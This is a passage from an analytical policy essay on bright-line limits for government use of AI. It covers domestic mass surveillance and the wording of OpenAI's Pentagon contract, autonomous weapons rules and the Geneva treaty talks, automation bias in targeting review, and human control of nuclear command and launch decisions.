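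One alternative is to forbid joining records from separate sources about identifiable people in the country without grounds to suspect them individually, since this is the act that does the damage. The table applies four definitions to six cases.

| Case | Any mass surveillance | Unlawful surveillance only | Covert bulk acquisition | Joining records on identifiable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras at a base compare all visitors with a watchlist | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if the cameras are in the open | Unclear |
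| Satellites film road traffic | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if covert | Allowed unless someone identifies drivers |
| Health officials study vaccination data | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without names |
| Planners map where Americans live near a target | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without names |
| A model searches purchased records for people who visited a mosque and then travelled | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed, as analysis | Forbidden |
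| A model hacks a hospital network for patient files | Forbidden | Forbidden without legal authority | Forbidden | Allowed until someone joins the files to others |

No column has a satisfactory answer in every row. A ban on joining records handles the mosque search correctly but doesn't cover the hospital theft, so it would also need a ban on covert acquisition. It is also unclear whether the ban should cover the cameras, because matching a face to a watchlist joins two records. A drafter could permit the match if the base deletes the images of everyone who isn't on the list. Each such addition makes the limit longer and gives lawyers more to argue over, but the result could still be a bright line if the exceptions are fixed in advance.

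### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI published one surveillance clause from its Pentagon contract on 28 February 2026 and two more sentences on 2 March. The differences in wording show that a single word can greatly affect what such a clause means.

The February clause forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. Hardly any government monitoring is unconstrained, since agencies have written procedures and limits on how long they keep data. An agency that watched millions of people under such procedures could say it complied. The word "private" creates a second gap, because officials may not regard information that anyone can buy as private. The sentence ends with "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and the other rules the clause lists, and those rules largely do not restrict purchases of data.

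The March text no longer includes the word "unconstrained". In it, the Pentagon agrees not to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. The word "mass" does not appear either, so on a literal reading the sentence protects even a single American, which goes further than OpenAI's public red line. But the sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws". *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions to the wording, including one from the head of a law firm, who thought those opening words might limit the ban to what the law already forbids, and that the law could change.

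The same lawyer objected to the word "intentionally" because intent is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. For example, an analyst could have a model examine every passenger on a busy domestic route in search of foreign spies, knowing that most of the passengers are American, and then claim that the Americans were never the intended subjects.

The second March sentence is the most important because it addresses the gap in the law. In it, the Pentagon accepts that the limit covers deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Because the limit covers using the data as well as buying it, it also applies to the analysis that Wittes would leave unrestricted. Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official quoted by thezvi, said that if both sides carried out the sentence in good faith, it would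 go beyond current law and add a restriction the country needs.

Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer looking for a loophole. The lawyer would say that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, roughly the interception of communications with a device, so studying purchased records isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might imply watching somebody over time, so a single question, such as who visited a mosque in Tulsa and also booked a trip to New York, would be neither. The lawyer would also exploit the phrase "the Department understands", which is weaker than a plain prohibition.

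This reading is clever but strained. If studying purchased data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the words about purchased data would have no effect, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. The point about one-off questions is harder to dismiss. A model makes single searches so powerful that an agency may not need to watch anyone continuously. A drafter could close this gap by adding "searching" or "profiling" to the list of verbs. Charlie Bullock, another critic, called the new language a significant improvement but said that outsiders could not judge it without the full contract.

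OpenAI's published answers date from before the March change. In them, the company said it was confident that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. It cited its safety stack (the filters, trained refusals and monitoring around the model), the contract, existing law, and its cleared staff who work alongside the government. It added that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

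That assurance is of little use unless both sides mean the same thing by the phrase. According to thezvi, who relies partly on private sources, Anthropic offered late in its own negotiations to allow work on FISA material if it did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on that analysis. If this is right, officials wanted to do something that Anthropic considered mass surveillance and they did not. Bullock was puzzled that the Pentagon would then accept such similar language from OpenAI.

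### Whose privacy counts

Critics object that all these limits are arbitrary because they protect only a country's own people. A person in Lagos has as much interest in keeping her medical history private as a person in Ohio. Even the warrant requirement reformers want for Section 702 would protect only US persons, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out, so agencies could still search foreigners' messages without a warrant.

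The boundary is also inconsistent. In surveillance law a "US person" is, roughly, a citizen or permanent resident. A foreign student in Chicago is neither, so OpenAI's clause doesn't clearly protect her, although Section 702 forbids the agencies from targeting her while she is in the country. An American who moves to Lyon is still a US person, but an agency might watch him without calling it "domestic" surveillance.

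The better defence of a domestic limit rests on the state's power over the people who live under it, not on whose privacy is worth more. A government can arrest, prosecute and deport them. With a file on every judge, journalist and opposition candidate, it could also protect itself from losing an election, and so take away citizens' means of correcting its other abuses. Foreign governments can rarely do these things to them. The argument supports protecting everyone within the state's reach, including the student in Chicago and foreigners whom the state controls by force. Microsoft acted on something like this view in 2025, when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit over the surveillance of Palestinians.

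In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the right to private communications binds the country's foreign intelligence service even when it monitors foreigners abroad. The court allowed such monitoring but required tighter rules and independent oversight. A worldwide ban on bulk collection would be much harder for governments to accept. American officials say more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Democracies could instead combine a bright line at home with a standard abroad, though they would also have to stop allies from collecting data on one another's citizens and exchanging it.

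## Weapons that choose and attack targets

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. It covers a ship's gun that fires by itself at anything flying fast towards the ship, but not an advanced missile that flies itself to a target a pilot has chosen.

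Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy tanks. If an operator picks a tank and the drone steers itself into it, the drone is semi-autonomous and the operator is "in the loop". If the drone finds and attacks tanks while an operator watches and can call it off, the operator is "on the loop", and the directive classifies the drone as autonomous. If nobody is watching, people usually call the drone fully autonomous. The army might instead use software that analyzes satellite images and lists the tanks most worth attacking, and an officer would then order an air strike. This software is a decision-support system, which the directive does not cover because it isn't a weapon.

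An operator can also select a group of targets, such as one column of tanks, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous when it searches for and attacks them. The physicist Mark Gubrud complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015 that this let weapons avoid the directive's strictest review even if they find and attack targets largely by themselves.

### What the directive allows

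The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," a standard it has kept since 2012. It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and it does not forbid any category of autonomous weapon. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise human judgment by deciding to launch a weapon in a certain place and under certain rules, without approving each target.

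The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three to approve it before troops receive it. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it keeps to the time and area its commander intended or else stops and requests instructions. If its software changes, for example through machine learning, they must test it again. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles don't need the senior review if they do not target people.

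NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026. As of early December, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued one, so people outside government don't know what, if anything, has changed. Members of Congress may know more, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change, and explain it, within 30 days. The definitions are an obvious candidate for revision. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

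The Pentagon is building an organisation to use more of such weapons. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law. Many of the command's drones will be remotely piloted, so its name doesn't reliably indicate how much its weapons will decide for themselves.

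### If the objection is unreliability

Dario Amodei of Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons only because today's models are unreliable. In the statement Wittes quotes, Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making these systems more reliable.

Anyone who relies on this argument alone will hold a position close to the Pentagon's written policy, which allows an autonomous weapon once it has passed its tests. The remaining dispute is over who runs the tests and how good the results must be. A supplier that wants its limit to expire at the right time could specify a maximum error rate, the conditions for measuring it and an outside tester. Anthropic has not published such a threshold.

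Frontier models are also hard to test for use in weapons. Suppliers replace them every few months, and the directive would require more testing each time a weapon's model was replaced. A model can also give different answers to the same input. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that such "non-deterministic" systems make a weapon's behaviour far less predictable. And if a thousand drones run the same model, an enemy who finds a way to fool one can fool them all, whereas a thousand soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

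The usual reply is that machines may err less than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, because it need not fear for its life. Russia's delegate took a similar position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human error has killed many people. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. They had reported that it was descending towards them, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

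The ICRC answers that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning about weapons makers' sales claims, but it can't settle whether the newer weapons spare civilians, since nobody knows how the same wars would have gone with older ones.

A machine with a lower error rate than human officers can still kill more civilians if it attacks more targets. Suppose officers working by hand approve 100 targets a day and get two wrong. A machine that errs half as often but attacks 1,000 targets a day gets ten wrong. The machine reduces wrong strikes overall only if the army would have attacked the other 900 targets anyway, or if the faster campaign ends the war sooner. People who argue about machine accuracy often leave out the number of targets.

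### If the objection is responsibility

A different argument, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable weapon, is that a person must answer for a killing and a person must be able to refuse to kill. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office said, "Some decisions must forever remain with the human being," according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

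Of the two demands, accountability is the easier to meet. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. Prosecutors usually have to show that an officer intended the harm, knew of it or was reckless, and none of these may be true of an officer who launched a well-tested weapon. But an honest human mistake leaves the same gap in accountability. A legislature could narrow it by making the officer who launches the weapon legally responsible for whatever it does, or by requiring the state to pay compensation.

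An artillery officer chooses where and when a shell lands, even without knowing exactly whom it will kill. Someone who releases a weapon to search a province for a week has chosen much less. Limiting the area and duration of an attack would therefore restore a good deal of responsibility without requiring a person to approve every target.

A soldier's ability to refuse an order is harder to replace. In 1968 the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers at My Lai and stopped part of a massacre. Most of the soldiers obeyed their orders, so human conscience is an unreliable safeguard. But a government that wants troops to fire on a crowd has to find enough people willing to do it, and it can't be sure beforehand that they will. Autonomous weapons would remove that uncertainty by removing the need for willing soldiers, much as a model that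 reads everyone's files replaces thousands of willing analysts.

Companies can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and the model might refuse them more consistently than soldiers do. But a government that controls the software could remove the refusal from every weapon in one update, so a population that relies on such refusals for protection is relying on whoever controls the updates.

This argument justifies a permanent line against autonomous attacks on people, but not a ban on all autonomous weapons, because shooting down a missile doesn't require a conscience. It also counts against systems with a human in the loop if that person has no time to think or faces punishment for saying no.

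### Rivals who will not wait

An army that observes a bright line on these weapons may face an enemy that doesn't. The war in Ukraine shows the military pressure to abandon the line. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that needs a person's approval at the last moment becomes useless when the link fails.

An army can get part of this advantage without crossing the line. If the pilot chooses a vehicle before the jamming starts and the drone follows it for the last kilometre, a person has still selected the target. The army gives up only drones that search for a new target after losing contact. This could be a serious loss in a war between large drone fleets, and a greater one if the enemy learned to break the link early. But these drones also carry the greatest risk of hitting the wrong target, because nobody can correct them.

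Countries face less pressure from rivals to use frontier models in weapons than to build autonomous weapons in general. A drone needs a small, fast program that recognises vehicles, and armies can build one without a large language model. A supplier that withholds its model from weapons therefore puts its own country at less of a disadvantage than a ban on autonomous weapons would, at least while specialised software does the job as well. For the same reason, its refusal does little to stop autonomous weapons.

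### Missile and drone defence

A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about 30 seconds. A crew that had to approve each shot against a salvo would probably lose its ship. Navies have used guns with automatic modes against missiles for decades, and a ban on autonomous weapons that made no exception for these guns would be unpopular and dangerous.

Wittes points out that debris from intercepted weapons regularly kills people, and asks whether Anthropic would really object to Claude running such a defence. Anthropic's wording leaves the answer unclear. In its lawsuit, Anthropic says its policy forbids lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", and Amodei defines full autonomy as taking people out of the loop "entirely". Having a crew watch an automatic gun, with the power to stop it, may well count as oversight. If so, Anthropic would also allow the supervised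 drone that chooses which tanks to attack, a weapon many campaigners want to ban.

An exception for defence needs its own limits, because an army can call almost any weapon defensive. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, built to stop aircraft and missiles, shot down a British jet and an American one over Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system ran largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. An exception could cover only uncrewed targets such as missiles and drones. That rule would have prohibited firing on the two jets, but it would not stop a battery from firing on a jet that it misidentifies as a missile.

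The Pentagon wants to buy more of these defences quickly. A November memo, described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), is meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons.

### When a model only ranks targets

A decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, so it crosses neither company's line on weapons. Whether the person really decides depends partly on how much time they have. If an army keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, they have 14,400 minutes a day between them.

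| Targets a day | Minutes for each target |
|---|---|
| 342 (the average in the Iran campaign) | 42 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |

These are upper limits, because they assume nobody takes a break and only one person looks at each target. Fourteen minutes may be enough to compare a building with a recent photograph if the photograph is ready. In 1.4 minutes, a reviewer can do little more than read the model's summary and enter a decision. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024, citing intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to check targets independently.

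More time would help only if reviewers used it to question the machine. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it caught the event about 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid caught 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments, which they had been told never failed, contradicted it.

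In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested the same tendency with simulated drone strikes. In two experiments, 558 people judged whether briefly shown images showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants decided whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, most people changed their answer. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

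Deference also varies with experience. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. Training might help, but a short course could increase over-reliance.

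None of these participants was a targeting officer with lives at stake, so the percentages do not carry over to a military staff. The effect probably runs in the same direction, though, given what the Patriot inquiry found among trained crews. An army could measure the effect by adding targets it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many its reviewers approve. It could also have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's. A cap on the number of targets per reviewer would be simple to check from the system's logs, but an officer can spend 14 minutes looking at a screen without thinking about the target.

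Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. It welcomed a reference to the problem in a draft negotiated in Geneva. A ban confined to weapons that act alone would not address automation bias.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile struck a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American newspapers reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry blamed American forces, who had apparently relied on outdated information about the building, which had once belonged to a naval base next door.

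The American military was still using Claude during the war, but no public evidence establishes that any model helped choose the school. Amodei has said that such a use, if it occurred, would not have breached Anthropic's limits. This is correct under the company's definition of an autonomous weapon, because if Claude had put the building on a target list and an officer had approved it, a person would have been in the loop.

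The case is a serious objection to treating autonomy as the main danger. If the reports are right, people made the decision, and the school was hit because the data was old. A model working from the same database could repeat that kind of error across hundreds of targets. It could also catch the error, for instance by checking the entry against recent satellite images or a school's website. The result depends on how the military sets up the system and whether anyone has to act on the model's warnings.

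The entry on civilian casualty estimates in the rescinded 2024 framework was the rule closest to this problem. Even this might not have saved the children, since an estimate based on the belief that a building is a barracks will not include pupils. A more direct rule would require a fresh check of what a building is used for shortly before each planned strike, whether or not an AI model was involved.

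### OpenAI's clause on weapons

OpenAI's public limit is broader than Anthropic's because it rules out any use of its models to "direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI's contract is looser, and states only that the models will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

This condition may hardly ever apply, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which the American government has long distinguished from human control. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, a few days after OpenAI signed, the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no policy requires human control, except for nuclear weapons, so the clause forbids nothing. OpenAI could reply that the clause must have been meant to have some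 effect, and that it at least covers weapons approved on condition that an operator supervises them.

The word "independently" narrows the clause further. If a model picks targets for a drone swarm while an operator watches, the Pentagon can say the model is not acting independently. The public limit would still forbid this use.

The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. This is a real commitment, but it assumes such uses may go ahead after testing. The contract gives the directive's version date in the testing requirement but not in the words about human control, so the Pentagon could argue that a looser directive would loosen the requirement for human control. Even if OpenAI is right that the contract locks in today's standards, those standards allow autonomous weapons.

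OpenAI has said it is confident that its models cannot power such weapons, and it relies heavily on keeping the models in the cloud and off devices such as drones. This technical safeguard doesn't fix the clause. To match the public limit, the clause could say that the model will not select a target for attack unless a person has approved that target. The Pentagon might have refused that wording, but it would have made the limit clear to both sides.

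### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

The ICRC wants a treaty with two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. The second would limit the types of target, area, duration and scale of use for all others. The ICRC doesn't ask for a person to approve every shot, so its treaty could still allow missile defence.

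The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. It would outlaw weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon could reliably spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the technology.

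For the second tier, it would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, whose status doesn't depend on how they are being used at the time. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but a weapon that strikes it in the afternoon may kill commuters.

These two rules are clearer than any company's limit on weapons. People who disagree about the policy could usually agree on whether a weapon's target profile represents a person. For example, an attack on a tank may kill the soldier inside, but the weapon's target profile represents the tank. The ban on unpredictable weapons is vaguer, because every weapon is unpredictable to some degree.

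The draft that government experts took up in August 2026 contained neither rule, though earlier versions had included the limit to targets that are military by nature. The draft kept other safeguards, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to retain two of them: only a person may change a weapon's targets and mission, and people must be able to deactivate it.

The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that its definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. On his reading, a weapon is autonomous if soldiers name only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which objects to attack, but if they identify a particular formation and send a weapon after it, the soldiers have chosen the targets. This interpretation closes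 much of the gap that Gubrud saw in the American directive.

States agreed on the text but disagreed about its effect. Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control. Russia wanted each state to decide what forms human control should take. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

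The parties then met for a review conference, which ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which considered existing law sufficient. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

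Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding treaty or are open to negotiating one. They could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties, and Russia has called discussion of autonomous weapons in other forums counterproductive. So the 98 states must choose between a stronger treaty that the main military powers would probably reject and a weaker one that those powers might sign.

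## Nuclear command and control

The United States, China, Britain and France have accepted a rule of "human control" for nuclear weapons, although American diplomats have resisted one for weapons in general. The four countries' promises mostly concern the last steps before a nuclear strike, when a leader decides whether to launch and crews carry out the order. Militaries are more likely to use AI models earlier, while officers are still working out whether an attack is under way and what to tell the leader.

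### From a sensor to a launch

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take half as long. A president who wants to retaliate before the missiles land may have less than ten minutes to decide. The American path to a launch has six steps.

1. Sensors. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars on the ground later track the missiles. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile.
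2. Warning assessment. Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, a test launch or a fault. A model could compare a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, spot a failing sensor, or search intelligence reports for signs of an attack.
3. Options. Advisers brief the president on war plans that officers prepared in advance. A model could rank the plans, estimate how many people each would kill, or draft a new one.
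4. Decision. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and nobody else has to agree. A model could advise the president, or a government could let software decide.
5. Authentication. The president gives a code as proof of identity, and officers send the crews a coded order to check against codes of their own. Ordinary cryptography does this well, so a model has little to add, though an impostor could use one to imitate a voice.
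6. Launch. At least two people must act together to fire a missile. A government could replace them with quite simple software.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear work was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work in the Pentagon's use of AI, although the Pentagon was using AI in the cyber defence of nuclear command systems. In September, Agahi notes, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

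A frontier model could also become part of nuclear command and control without anyone deciding to put it there. The Pentagon has a strategy for linking its forces' sensors and commanders in one network, with AI to sort the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). An officer assessing a warning might then read a summary that a model wrote for another purpose, without knowing that a model wrote it.

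### What governments have promised

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes two earlier commitments: the 2022 pledge by Britain, France and the United States, and the statement by Biden and Xi. AGORA's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence* reproduces Section 1638, a nuclear provision in the American defence act for fiscal 2025. The table compares these texts with the nuclear clause of the 2024 framework.

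| Text | Key words | Warning and advice | Decision | Authentication and launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Partly | By implication | Yes |
| US framework, October 2024 (rescinded) | A person must take part in actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Partly | By implication | Yes |
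| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| US defence act, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No | By implication | Yes |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

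The American commitments cover warning and advice only through the word "informing". An officer who tells the president that missiles are coming is surely taking an action critical to informing the president's decision. But the officer could comply by reading a model's assessment aloud, because the 2022 pledge and the framework require a person to be involved without limiting how much that person may rely on a machine. Each government also decides for itself which actions are "critical".

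Congress, by contrast, endorsed the "considered use" of AI to strengthen early warning networks in Section 1638. The same section states that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and human action in carrying them out. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, confirms that the provision allows AI in early warning.

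The General Assembly's demand is the only one that plainly covers the whole path, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its disarmament committee had approved the draft a month earlier by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from Singapore's RSIS, lists Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

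Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China abstained for similar reasons. These four governments had already promised human control of the decision, so they probably wanted to stay free to use AI in the earlier steps. Pakistan complained that the text did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage these systems and left out nuclear risks from AI outside command and control.

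Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it has made no public pledge of human control comparable to those of the other four. This is a serious gap in a bright line because Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and particularly as it has already built a partly automatic launch system.

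### What still binds the United States

President Trump rescinded the 2024 framework, the only one of these texts that gave agencies a direct order. His memorandum, NSPM-11, never mentions nuclear weapons. It does require AI that respects the "chain of command", which the White House defines as a succession of "individuals". A lawyer could argue that software is not an individual and so can't hold launch authority, but the definition is a weak basis for such an important limit. The classified annex may contain a firmer one.

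Section 1638 is still law, and a president can't repeal it alone, but it only declares a policy and sets no penalty. It would not stop a president from acting on a model's warning or asking a model which cities to destroy. The 2022 pledge and the statement with Xi are political commitments that the administration could withdraw at any time, though there is no public sign that it has withdrawn either. Older safety rules that require two people to act together at key points never depended on the framework, so its end did not affect them.

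Congress may add an actual prohibition. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would bar the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons, which would have covered part of the options step. The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon on autonomy in general, and both chambers must agree on one text.

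### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. Russia may still operate some form of the system.

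Perimeter is a hard case for any promise of human control. Software would have determined that the country's leaders were dead and given the power to launch to one frightened official in a bunker, who would probably have had no other source of information. Because that official still had to choose whether to launch, a government could claim that a system like this complies with the statement by Biden and Xi. A ban is much stronger if it names who must decide, as Section 1638 and the 2024 framework do by referring to decisions "by the President".

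A few American strategists want a similar system. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, cited in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before anyone could order retaliation. Automatic retaliation would remove that hope. It could also make an accidental war less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real.

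This last argument is the best one for a dead hand, but the United States already gets most of the benefit from its missile submarines. They are hidden at sea and would survive a first strike, so a president can wait without losing the ability to respond. Automation would add little and would create a new way to start a war by mistake. Hackers might also trigger or disable the system. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a city could not recover from a nuclear strike in the same way. A country with few submarines might find the case for automation more persuasive.

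A government might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are usually hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, but an automated system could launch without anyone having to make that choice. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. When Russia's threat was automated, respondents tended to find it more credible or were more willing to back down. The researchers call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" across the three studies, and answering a survey is very different from governing during an invasion.

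Even so, the experiment weakens the assumption that states give up nothing when they promise to leave launch decisions to humans. A leader who wants to seize territory could gain from breaking that promise. The leader would have to make the breach public, because an automated launch system can intimidate other states only if they know about it, though they might be unable to tell a real system from a bluff.

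### Petrov and the steps before the decision

People who argue for a human in the loop often cite Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early warning centre when satellite data indicated that missiles were coming from the United States. He judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. If he had, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation. Sunlight reflected from clouds had registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket engines.

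Petrov assessed warnings, a step that the statement by Biden and Xi doesn't cover, and had no authority to launch. The Soviet government could have replaced him with software without breaking such a promise, because a human leader would still have decided whether to launch after the software reported an attack. Anyone who believes that Petrov prevented a war therefore has a reason to extend the line beyond the launch decision.

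It isn't obvious that software would have done worse than Petrov, though. Agahi points out that AI could recognise a faulty sensor, and faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms. Petrov reasoned partly that a real American attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. A frontier model could produce the same argument, if only because its training text includes accounts of Petrov's decision. But nobody can test whether it would do so in a real crisis. There has never been a nuclear exchange to supply training data, and RSIS warns that a system that performs well in simulations may still struggle in real operations.

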